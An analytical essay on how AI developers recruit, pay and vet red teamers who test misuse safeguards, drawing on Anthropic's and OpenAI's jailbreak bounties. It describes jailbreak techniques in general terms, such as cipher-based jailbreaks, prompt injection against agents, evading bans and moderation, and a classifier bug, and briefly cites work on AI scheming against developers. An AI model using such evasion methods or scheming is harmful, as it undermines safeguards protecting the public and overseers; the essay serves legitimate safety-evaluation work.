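METR says the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. A member of the trial's team argues in the post that finding people to run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money, and that adding another model to an existing trial costs little. Even so, a developer with a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it could not run a trial like this each time.

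A study of evasion should be cheaper because it needs no laboratory. It would also produce a curve for each participant, which holds more information than a single success or failure. But it could still miss rare successes. If 1 novice in 100 could find a universal jailbreak, a study of 153 novices would have about a 21% chance of including none of them. The developer might then conclude that novices can't find one, even though one of the first few hundred misusers probably would.

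### Why recruits are poor substitutes

Real misusers can't be recruited, so studies rely on volunteers, and even those who know little about biology may not try as hard as a misuser would. In the laboratory trial, participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol. Their use of the AI models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Someone determined to build a weapon would probably have used the models more than the least active participants did.

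Recruits also have less time. The trial's 39 sessions total 156 hours, which a misuser could put in over four weeks of eight-hour days. Participants weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions, while a misuser could spend every evening reading about jailbreaks. METR warns that such trials might understate what AI can do in the real world, since many participants may be slow to learn to use it well and other people may later build tools that make this easier.

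Novices can also copy jailbreaks from experts. A study in which novices work alone for a few weeks would miss this almost entirely unless a suitable jailbreak was already public. A developer could include it by giving novices a working jailbreak and timing how long they take to apply it, but even a test this realistic would need an expert to find the jailbreak first.

Recruiting novices also raises a safety problem, because a successful participant would learn something dangerous. The developer could use harmless substitutes, but Wang and colleagues advise researchers who use them to assume a larger gap between test and reality. The developer would therefore lose some of the realism gained by recruiting novices.

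### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would come from measuring how long experts and novices take to get past the same safeguards, as the previous section suggested. Researchers could add a third group, made up of novices who can use any jailbreak they find or buy. They would need to repeat the test with several kinds of safeguard, because a single comparison wouldn't show whether the gap between the groups is stable.

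If novices working alone always took about five times as long as experts to break a safeguard, developers could keep hiring experts and multiply their times by five, which would give a realistic estimate from a fairly cheap test. If the ratio were 2 for some safeguards and 50 for others, no single multiplier would work, and developers would have a strong reason to test novices directly. If novices with access to other people's jailbreaks were nearly as fast as experts, the test with experts, which is meant to be pessimistic, would already be close to realistic.

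Neither the laboratory trial nor the study by Zhang and colleagues makes this comparison, though the latter comes closer because its novices encountered safeguards. In that study, 89.6% of participants with AI access indicated no difficulty overcoming the safeguards, but this is weak evidence that novices need little expert skill, because participants could switch between models from several companies. When the researchers ran four models by themselves on a long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. Some novices may have used a more permissive model instead of getting past a strict one.

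Another reason for caution is that the researchers used AI models to label participants' comments. The label for a model refusing a request appeared for 24.7% of participants with AI access and 22.1% of those without it, who shouldn't have had any refusals to report. A few may have been recalling earlier tasks, since ten participants alternated between the two conditions, but the similar figures suggest that the label was unreliable. The 89.6% figure comes from the same analysis.

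The study included experts, but they answered biology questions without any AI model. Their scores help measure how much novices gain from AI, but not how much faster an expert would get past its safeguards.

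## Hiring for skill at evading safeguards

Without a direct comparison of experts and novices, a developer that wants a red team stronger than misusers has to judge candidates by their credentials. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors for their technical skill and credentials in evading safeguards, but do not specify which credentials should count.

Red-teaming exercises vary widely in the expertise they require. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Some required no expertise, while others called for licensed professionals or security practitioners. In the paper's simulations with AI attackers, the wording of the instructions affected how often attacks succeeded. The simulations held expertise fixed, so they can't show how much it matters.

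### What each credential predicts

A candidate might offer past jailbreaks, results from bounties and competitions, or a career in computer security. The developer can also set a practical trial.

A past jailbreak is good evidence that someone can evade one kind of safeguard, but the skill may not carry over to another. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a large set of computer-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 86% succeeded when the model had only its refusal training, and fewer than 5% succeeded when classifiers also checked its inputs and outputs. Someone who has learned to beat refusals may therefore know many methods that fail against classifiers. However, the experiment tested prompts rather than people, and a skilled person might adapt to classifiers faster than a beginner.

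Success against AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, can be even less relevant. Contestants often plant instructions in a message or web page that the agent will read while working for somebody else. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which attempts to make agents leak confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time by this route and 7.8% when contestants addressed the agent directly. Planted instructions make the user the victim, but in the misuse cases discussed here the user is the attacker, so a contestant could have an excellent record and little practice at attacking as the user.

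Competition records make candidates easier to compare because everyone faced the same challenges, but an easy contest can't separate the best entrants. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest with 504 registrants, of whom 217 were active and the rest solved nothing. About a third of the active participants, or around 70 people, completed all 11 tasks. A developer could use this record to rule people out, but not to choose among those with perfect scores.

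Results vary more between participants in harder contests. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They report that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. This suggests that a few strong recruits may matter more than a large team, but the number of successes depends on effort as well as skill. For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so some of the leaders may have succeeded more often because they made more attempts.

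How much skill a success takes also depends on the model. Participants in that competition could choose which models to attack, and attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least. Fifty successes against one model could therefore represent far more skill than fifty against another. A developer would learn more from a candidate's successes per hour against a particular system than from their place on a leaderboard.

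Experience in computer security should help people find faults in the software around the model. During Anthropic's bounty for its classifiers, one report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged the answer. A real misuser could also exploit such errors, so a red team needs people who look for them. It is less clear that experience testing networks makes anyone better at getting a language model to answer a forbidden question.

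A practical trial is the most direct test of this skill, provided every candidate gets the same questions. In Anthropic's bounty, the hardest of the ten questions had 4 successful reports and the easiest had more than 30, so a candidate who drew the easy ones would look much better. The trial should also use safeguards similar to those the red team will face. An afternoon's trial still favours people who work quickly over those who might find something after a week.

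Clymer and colleagues propose dropping contractors who do much worse than the others. They intend this to keep people motivated, but it also works as a continuing trial. A developer could drop someone who was close to finding a universal jailbreak, since an evasion cost curve can stay flat until one is found.

### Contractors and open competitions

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case recruits red teamers both as contractors and through a public competition run as a bug bounty. The competition brings in a wider range of people, who should try a wider range of methods.

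Suppose each of ten contractors has a 20% chance of finding a given weakness. If they work in quite different ways, the chance that at least one finds it is about 89%. If they all learned the same methods and try them in the same order, the chance could be close to 20%, and hiring ten more people like them would hardly raise it.

Some evidence suggests that human red teamers share blind spots. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that they often miss unnatural-looking inputs that automated methods find. Those methods use access to a model's internals, which misusers of a commercial product normally lack, so not every missed input matters for misuse. The paper also cites findings that the most capable AI attackers perform about as well as experienced human red teamers, so they might be another source of variety.

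*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, experts at the UK and US government institutes, and academic papers. Most came from experienced red teamers attacking safeguards in use, and 19 of the 28 relied on ciphers. This could be a sign of shared habits, although the proportion may partly reflect which jailbreaks the researchers chose.

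### Anthropic's classifier bounty

Anthropic described in unusual detail how it recruited people to test a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. It advertised the bounty programme on its website and ran it through HackerOne, which manages such programmes.

Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applications. The application form asked about applicants' jailbreaking experience and included open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest-scoring applicants. Six people came by other routes. Most of those invited said they had jailbroken models before, and the group ranged from full-time bounty hunters and university professors to motivated newcomers.

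This was a fairly loose filter, since about half the applicants got in. A written application also tests how well people describe their skill, and a model may score fluent answers too highly. Anthropic could check this by comparing each person's score with their later results. Outsiders can't do so from the score distributions that Sharma and colleagues published.

Only 183 of the 405 became active, which the researchers defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by a classifier at least 3 times. For a later bounty, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who used their access for something else. Both rules are sensible, but they could also leave out a red teamer so skilled that the classifiers rarely blocked them.

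Over about two months, participants looked for a single method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic chose questions that it considered safe to show outsiders, and it described the system's design to participants. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which of its answers had passed. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered.

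Sharma and colleagues estimate that the red teaming took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This is about 26 hours per active participant if the others contributed little. They calculated the total from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported, and acknowledge that self-reports may make it too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all, including almost $3,000 for answering the survey.

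Participants submitted 113 reports, and the researchers analysed 85 after removing invalid, off-topic or outdated ones. No report succeeded on all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's. Nine succeeded on more than six questions by that standard. When the researchers required the unguarded model's full detail, no single report succeeded on more than five questions, but the most successful participant reached six by combining reports.

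In a February 2025 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for partial success, so his criticism applies more to the headline result than to the whole test. But asking for a universal jailbreak also favours testers skilled at building general methods, while a misuser might succeed with several narrow ones.

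### The public demonstration

Anthropic followed the bounty with a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants tried to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page on the classifiers (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. A chart on the page gives 339 as the number who passed the first level, so more people may have tried.

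Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods weren't general enough to qualify.

| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
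| Entry | By application | Open to the public |
| Length | About two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one resubmission per report | Automated grader, available throughout |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

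The comparison doesn't show that an open crowd is better than a selected group, because the bounty was itself fairly open and neither event tested a small team of contractors chosen for their skill. Participants in both events would belong to the competition pool in Clymer and colleagues' scheme.

The bounty and the demonstration also tested different systems. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration presumably used something close to it. Classifiers that block fewer harmless questions may let more jailbreaks through, although Anthropic found the newer version about as robust in automated tests. Anthropic acknowledges on its page that the immediate feedback in the demonstration would also have helped participants.

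Even if the systems had been identical, luck could explain the difference. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3%. If each of the 183 active participants in the bounty had the same chance of finding one, there was a 58% chance that none of them would. Calculating by hours of effort instead of number of people lowers this to about 28%, so finding none would still not be surprising.

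The demonstration shows that a public crowd can find a universal jailbreak within a week when nobody changes the system in response. It is less helpful for deciding whom to hire, because Anthropic named the winners but didn't describe their backgrounds. If they were outsiders with unusual ideas, a developer should run open competitions, but if they were specialists who happened to see the announcement, hiring more specialists might work as well.

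### Adding field experts

OpenAI has given more weight to knowledge of the field, with skill in adversarial testing as one qualification among several. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company first decides which subjects to test, then chooses outside red teamers to suit them. For GPT-4 it gave priority to areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. The mix of red teamers may also depend on education, age, gender, location and language.

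The hiring differs largely because the purposes differ. OpenAI wanted, among other things, to discover risks it hadn't anticipated, and a chemist or a lawyer may notice some that a professional jailbreaker would miss. Clymer and colleagues start with a known threat and want to know how long the safeguards will withstand it. The two purposes overlap, however. Red teamers working on an early DALL-E system found a type of prompt that got around its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

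Anthropic's bounty illustrates why evasion specialists may need help from field experts. A language model graded the answers by checking for key points from an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring reports had exploited this check. Their answers were often vague or very long, and mentioned enough of the expected points to score well without giving instructions that anyone could follow. The grader could also fail a useful answer. A field expert can catch both kinds of error and identify which steps of a project the answers leave unsolved.

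Having experts read every answer would cost more, but perhaps not prohibitively. The 113 reports contained at most 1,130 answers. At half an hour each, the review would take up to 565 hours, or about 12% of the estimated time spent on red teaming. The developer could save money by having experts read only the answers the grader passed, but they would miss any useful ones it failed.

If the aim is to learn about novices, the field expert should judge the answers but not help to obtain them. The developer then gets expert grading without giving the red team knowledge that a novice misuser would lack.

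Both kinds of expertise may become harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models, and more effort to jailbreak models with stronger defences.

### Vetting for trustworthiness

Anthropic had good reason to score applicants on ethics. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could publish or sell it, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. But vetting also removes the people who most resemble misusers, since someone who already sells jailbreaks would probably fail it or never apply.

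Honest people aren't worse at evasion, so vetting need not make a team less skilled. But a vetted team may know less about methods that circulate among people who would never report them, and its members may refuse to try anything illegal. The black-market purchases and expert adjustments that Clymer and colleagues propose would make up for some of these gaps, but the best methods may not be for sale, and the experts' adjustment is a guess.

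A developer can also match the vetting to the danger. It could let the public attack the safeguards with harmless substitute questions, and give the more sensitive requests and details of the safeguards only to vetted contractors who have agreed to keep them confidential. Some people whom vetting would exclude might then take part, but with less information than the contractors. If they failed where the contractors succeeded, the developer couldn't tell whether they lacked skill or information.

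## Paying for evasion that matches the threat model

Red teamers tend to work on whatever earns them money, so a developer should pay them for getting what a misuser would need, which is many useful answers from accounts that nobody flags or bans. A single embarrassing answer is much easier to get, and paying for one encourages red teamers to look for that instead.

With its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI is likewise less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. It hypothesizes that a misuser would need repeated help, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them down.

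Clymer and colleagues use the same idea to set red teamers' goal, which is to make the estimated risk as high as they can. Time they would have lost to bans counts against them. Suppose one red teamer gets 20 useful answers in 40 hours without a ban. Another gets 30 answers in 40 hours but would have lost five accounts, each of which takes 16 hours to replace. With those 80 hours added, the second took 4 hours per answer, compared with 2 for the first. A developer that paid per answer would pay the second more, even though the first found the more dangerous method.

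### Wages, bonuses and prizes

A contractor on a flat wage earns as much for running through a list of old jailbreaks as for inventing a new one, so the wage doesn't reward extra effort. Paying only for success rewards results and costs the developer nothing if nobody succeeds, but people may do weeks of good work and earn nothing. Clymer and colleagues would use both methods, paying contractors a flat wage with a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and paying bounty participants only for the requests they fulfil.

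The table compares three ways to pay someone for 100 hours of work. The $35,000 prize is the most that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak in March 2026. The wages and chances of success are invented.

| Pay scheme | Total if they find nothing | Total if they find a universal jailbreak | Average hourly pay at a 5% chance of success | Average hourly pay at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
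| $50 an hour | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $30 an hour plus the prize | $3,000 | $38,000 | $47.50 | $33.50 |
| Prize only | $0 | $35,000 | $17.50 | $3.50 |

If a red teamer is paid only a $35,000 prize for success, a 5% chance of winning it is worth $1,750, or $17.50 an hour for 100 hours of work. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1%, the same work is worth $3.50 an hour. Paying only for success therefore becomes a weaker incentive as safeguards improve, and skilled people may leave for better-paid work. To keep average pay at $17.50 an hour, the developer would have to raise the prize to $175,000.

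Real bounties have paid amounts in this range. Anthropic's payments work out to an average of about $20 an hour for its first classifier bounty and about $15 for the public demonstration. Most participants presumably earned much less, since a few people took the largest prizes. Some may have taken part out of interest or for their reputation, which would make the low pay matter less.

A wage makes up for the fall in average pay, but it doesn't restore the reward for trying hard. The contractor on $30 an hour gets $3,000 for 100 hours whether or not they try hard. If a serious effort over those hours brings a 1% chance of the prize, it adds an average of $350, the same as for somebody with no wage. The bonus should therefore start long before anyone finds a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues propose a bonus that does this, because it depends on the contractor's risk score, which goes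 up as they fulfil more requests.

Even such a bonus pays little if the safeguards are so strong that nobody gets useful answers. The developer could then pay for well-documented failures, such as a new line of attack with a clear record of what blocked it. This would keep people exploring, though it would also favour those who write good reports.

### Boredom and the threat of dismissal

Clymer and colleagues propose dropping weak performers partly because they worry that red teamers will get bored and stop looking for new attacks. The proposal seems likely to have several side effects, which they don't discuss.

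The developer may drop people who were just unlucky. Suppose ten equally skilled contractors each have a 20% chance of finding something new in any month. After one month, about eight of them will have found nothing. Each has a 26% chance of finding nothing in six months. A poor record is weak evidence of low skill until the contractor has had a long trial, and the trial needs to be longer when the safeguards are better.

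Contractors who fear for their jobs may also stick to methods that reliably produce a few answers, because a new idea could take weeks and lead nowhere. The whole team could end up working in much the same way. Contractors have reason to hide promising methods from one another too, while misusers may share theirs on a forum.

Dropping the weakest contractors raises the team's average skill, which suits a developer that wants a cautious estimate. But if the remaining contractors stop attempting anything ambitious, the estimate becomes less cautious, and the developer may not notice because everyone's scores still look respectable.

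A developer can reduce these problems by guaranteeing contracts for several months and by judging red teamers only after reading the logs of what they tried. It could also pay part of the bonus to anyone whose idea helped a colleague succeed.

A developer could relieve boredom more gently by giving its jailbreak red team new questions or a new version of the classifiers every few weeks, and by paying experienced people more to stay. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar incentives in OpenAI's bounty for software flaws, which will include short campaigns with separate bonus money for testing newly launched features. The bounty also has a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at the higher tiers.

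### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. That bounty was by invitation only and ended in May 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has no end date and pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model.

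Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It alone decides the awards, which creates a conflict of interest and affects what the prize is worth to an entrant. Someone who expected a company to reject half of all good reports would value the 5% chance in the example at $8.75 an hour instead of $17.50.

OpenAI has run a series of biology bounties with more specific tasks. It set the first rules in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and changed them in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize (OpenAI, 2026).

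| Announced | Model | Task | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions from a clean chat | $25,000 for the first success; $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | One prompt that gets answers to all five questions from a clean chat, without triggering moderation | $25,000 for the first success |
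| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models, with GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

In all four, OpenAI may also make smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion. The announcements give the rules but no outcomes, and participants sign confidentiality agreements, so someone may have won without the public knowing. OpenAI might have doubled the prize because too few people were succeeding, or because it had received a good jailbreak and wanted more.

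Until July 2026, OpenAI promised the main prize only to the first person to succeed, which lowers each entrant's expected pay. If 50 teams each have a 5% chance of success and are equally fast, each has about a 1.8% chance of coming first. For 100 hours of work, a $25,000 prize is worth an average of about $4.60 an hour, compared with $12.50 if OpenAI paid everyone who succeeded. Advertising such a bounty widely brings in more ideas but gives each entrant less reason to work hard. Anthropic avoids this by paying for every novel universal jailbreak.

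### What other buyers might pay

A novice with less than $30,000 couldn't match Anthropic's top prize of $35,000 or OpenAI's $50,000, even by spending everything on one jailbreak. But a seller could earn as much as OpenAI's prize by selling the same jailbreak to ten novices for $5,000 each, although each sale makes it more likely that the developer hears about the jailbreak and fixes it.

A criminal group or a state could offer much more. It is hard to say how much, but the amounts OpenAI pays for reports of software flaws give a rough idea of what a serious weakness can be worth. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, or $172,000 with bonuses, which is more than three times the prize for a universal jailbreak in biology. The comparison is loose because a software flaw can cause quite different damage, such as exposing customers' data.

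A developer can get good reports without matching the highest bidder. Many people would never sell a jailbreak to a criminal, and anyone who does risks arrest or not getting paid. If the threat model covers only novices, the test can be useful even if a state could outbid the developer. If it includes well-funded criminal groups, the developer has more reason to worry that the best jailbreaks are going to other buyers.

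The prize also has to compete with the rewards of publishing. Anthropic lets participants say that they took part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements are similarly broad. Researchers who build their careers on publications may get only cash in return for accepting these limits.

### How the definition of success steers effort

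A developer that offers large prizes for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report narrow ones. Someone who gets detailed answers to two of OpenAI's five questions may receive a smaller award or nothing, and can't know which in advance. Simon Willison's complaint about partial jailbreaks applies more strongly here than to Anthropic's first bounty, which based payment on the number of questions answered.

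OpenAI has a reasonable argument for putting universal jailbreaks first, at least in cybersecurity. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a separate jailbreak for each one would make the model perform worse and take the attacker far more work. However, a misuser might combine several narrow jailbreaks. OpenAI's 2025 rules covered this case by offering the $10,000 prize to a team that used several prompts, but the company dropped that prize in April 2026 and left such cases to its discretion.

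Asking for one prompt from a clean chat narrows the search further. It favours people who can fit a whole method into a single message over people who get around a model's safeguards gradually over a conversation, although a misuser could do either.

OpenAI's ban on triggering moderation, added in September 2025, brings the task closer to real misuse because red teamers must also avoid detection. But it may be too strict as a pass-or-fail rule, since a method that triggered moderation on one question in ten could still be useful to someone with a spare account. Counting the time needed to replace lost accounts, as Clymer and colleagues do, would lower that method's score without disqualifying it.

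OpenAI also pays for some evasion skills separately. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the company's public bounty for safety problems covers ways to get around suspensions and bans but excludes jailbreaks, which it handles in private campaigns. Someone who is good at evading bans and suspensions can therefore earn money without also being good at jailbreaking. But a misuser needs both skills, so somebody still has to test whether the methods work together.

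### Paying by severity

A developer could encourage people to report narrow jailbreaks by paying according to severity. In 2026, when it made its model Claude Fable 5 available again, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It intends the scale to help developers and governments describe jailbreaks consistently, and doesn't propose it as a pay scale. The scale has four parts:

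- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

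The four scores add up to an initial level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the initial level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous by itself, for instance because it reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software. This option matters for narrow jailbreaks, since a technique that works on only one flaw scores 0 for breadth.

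Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0.

A developer could set a payment for each level. If level 1 paid $1,000 and each further level paid three times as much as the one before, level 4 would pay $27,000. A red teamer would then know the minimum payment for a narrow jailbreak and could decide whether it was worth writing up.

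Discoverability would be a poor basis for pay, though. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero. This makes sense for judging how urgent a problem is, but pay based on it would be lowest for the hardest discoveries, and people could raise their payment by leaking a jailbreak before reporting it. A developer should leave discoverability out when it sets payments, or pay extra for difficult finds that stay confidential.

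The scale would also need to change for biology, where breadth might mean how many stages of a weapons project a jailbreak covers. Experts in the field would have to judge the capability gain, which would add to the cost of each report.

### Instructions

A developer's instructions can also affect what a red team finds. Feffer and colleagues measured this effect with simulations in their November 2026 study, after reviewing 228 exercises and methods. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red teamers, including ones run by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For each version, the same model then wrote and refined 100 attacks on each of five target models. Of the 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 gave valid results.

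Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. When the instructions defined the harm, 15.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. Short and long instructions both led to higher success rates than medium-length ones. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific.

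The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the level of detail, which the researchers varied directly. Only some of the five original sets had examples, so other differences between the sets could explain part of the gap.

The study doesn't test pay, because the attackers in the main simulations and in a replication were AI models. The human exercises in the review offered incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to help make AI safer, but the researchers marked incentives as "not applicable" in the simulations. The study leaves open whether a bonus would make people try harder and whether people would respond to examples as the models did.

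The researchers recommend that developers disclose their instructions, since nobody can interpret a success rate without them. Developers should disclose how they pay contractors for the same reason. A developer could also test the effect of pay by randomly assigning contractors to a wage, a wage with a bonus, or a prize, and giving them all the same instructions and questions. Comparing the groups' evasion cost curves would show how much the pay scheme affects the estimate.

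### Gaming the grader

Paying for high scores encourages red teamers to seek whatever the grader rewards instead of useful answers, as happened in Anthropic's first classifier bounty. Clymer and colleagues set a limit of one submission every five minutes to discourage this, but that still allows 96 submissions in an eight-hour day, enough for a patient person to learn what scores well.

The limit works better with a second check that red teamers can't practise against. For example, the developer could withhold some questions, try each reported jailbreak on them, and have a field expert read the answers before paying. This would also reveal methods that work only on the published questions.

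OpenAI used a check of this kind with outside red teams testing GPT-5.6. It first filtered the jailbreaks with grading rubrics, then tried them on long cybersecurity tasks that the model had to complete, so an answer that only mentioned the right points would not pass.

OpenAI reports how the best jailbreak from its automated search performed on one set of tasks, CyberGym. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. Against the safeguards, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened them. A developer could use both measurements to set a bonus, since a misuser needs a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards and leaves the model capable. In biology, completing the task could mean doing dangerous laboratory work, so the developer has to rely more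 on experts who read the answers.

### Hoarding

Red teamers may also hold back what they find. Someone with two jailbreaks could report one, wait for the developer to fix it, then report the other as a new discovery. Rising prizes also give people a reason to wait. Someone who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June 2026 could have claimed up to $50,000 instead of $25,000 by waiting until mid-July to report it, as long as nobody else reported it first. Contractors on a wage have a different reason to delay if they think success will end their contract.

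Hoarding jailbreaks makes safeguards look stronger than they are. If a contractor withholds a universal jailbreak for a month, their evasion cost curve stays flat for a month longer than it should, and misusers may find the same method during that time.

Pogorelec reports that when OpenAI raised the rewards in its bounty for software flaws, it applied the new amounts to reports still awaiting payment and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. A developer could do the same for jailbreaks, so that people lose less by reporting early. Paying only the first person to report a method also discourages waiting, but leaves others who found it independently with nothing. For contractors, the developer could guarantee the wage for a fixed period after a success.

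The developer can also use its usage logs to date a success from when the red teamer first got a good answer, instead of from when they reported it. The logs would not show anything the red teamer worked out on another account or another company's model.

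## Equity, employment and other conflicts of interest

A red teamer who owns shares in the developer may have a reason never to report a jailbreak, because a serious one can delay a release, which can lower the value of the shares. People who hoard jailbreaks, by contrast, usually mean to report them eventually.

Suppose a red teamer has $1 million in equity and finds a universal jailbreak a week before release. Reporting it earns a $10,000 bonus but delays the release, which cuts the value of the shares by 2%, or $20,000. The red teamer ends up $10,000 worse off for reporting it. With the same bonus and fall in value, reporting pays only for someone with less than $500,000 in equity. Even a $35,000 prize, the most that Anthropic offers, would not cover the loss for someone with more than $1.75 million.

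The loss can also be larger than 2%. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

Many red teamers who hold equity in the company would still report a jailbreak, and anyone who hid one would be risking their job. Equity may do more damage by leading red teamers to go home on time rather than keep trying, drop a method that half works, or describe a finding as less serious than it is. None of this looks like misconduct, and they may not be aware of doing it, but it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

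### The rule against equity

Clymer and colleagues say that contracted red teamers should not have equity in the developer or stand to gain substantially from the model's release. The second condition would also exclude, for example, someone who owns no shares but whose start-up is waiting to build a product on the model. Clymer and colleagues list employees as possible red team members but warn that employees may want to avoid interfering with a release.

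Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, make similar proposals for a different test, in which the red team plays an AI system that secretly works against its developer. They suggest tying part of the red team's pay to the size of the flaws it finds and giving its members no stock options. They also suggest bringing in outside bodies such as government institutes, and encouraging a culture in which people report flaws even when doing so harms the organisation. But they suggest that owning stock could help the team that builds the defences, because it ties that team to the organisation's long-term interests. They regard the whole matter as an open problem.

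The same reasoning could apply to a red teamer, since silence can also cost them money. Suppose a misuser later exploiting the hidden jailbreak would cause a scandal that cut the value of the red teamer's shares by 20%, or $200,000. Reporting the jailbreak now costs the red teamer $10,000 after the bonus. Silence is therefore the worse choice financially if the chance of a scandal is above 5%. An employee who expects to hold the shares for ten years might well think the chance is that high.

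Someone who plans to sell their shares soon after the release has less to lose from a later scandal. This matters more when a company is about to list its shares, as Anthropic was in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Equity is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because the red teamer in the example can lose at most $1 million, however many people an attack kills.

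Having other people test the same system can weaken the conflict, because the red teamer's shares lose value no matter who reports the jailbreak, but only the person who reports it gets the bonus. If there is a 60% chance that somebody else will report it before release, staying silent saves the red teamer an average of only $8,000, which is less than the bonus. A developer that has to use red teamers with equity should therefore have outsiders test the system at the same time.

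Neither paper gives data on how equity affects a red team's results, so the rule rests on reasoning about incentives. The rule is sensible, and a developer that hires contractors can follow it easily. But a developer can't tell from that reasoning whether equity makes a red team 1% or 50% less effective.

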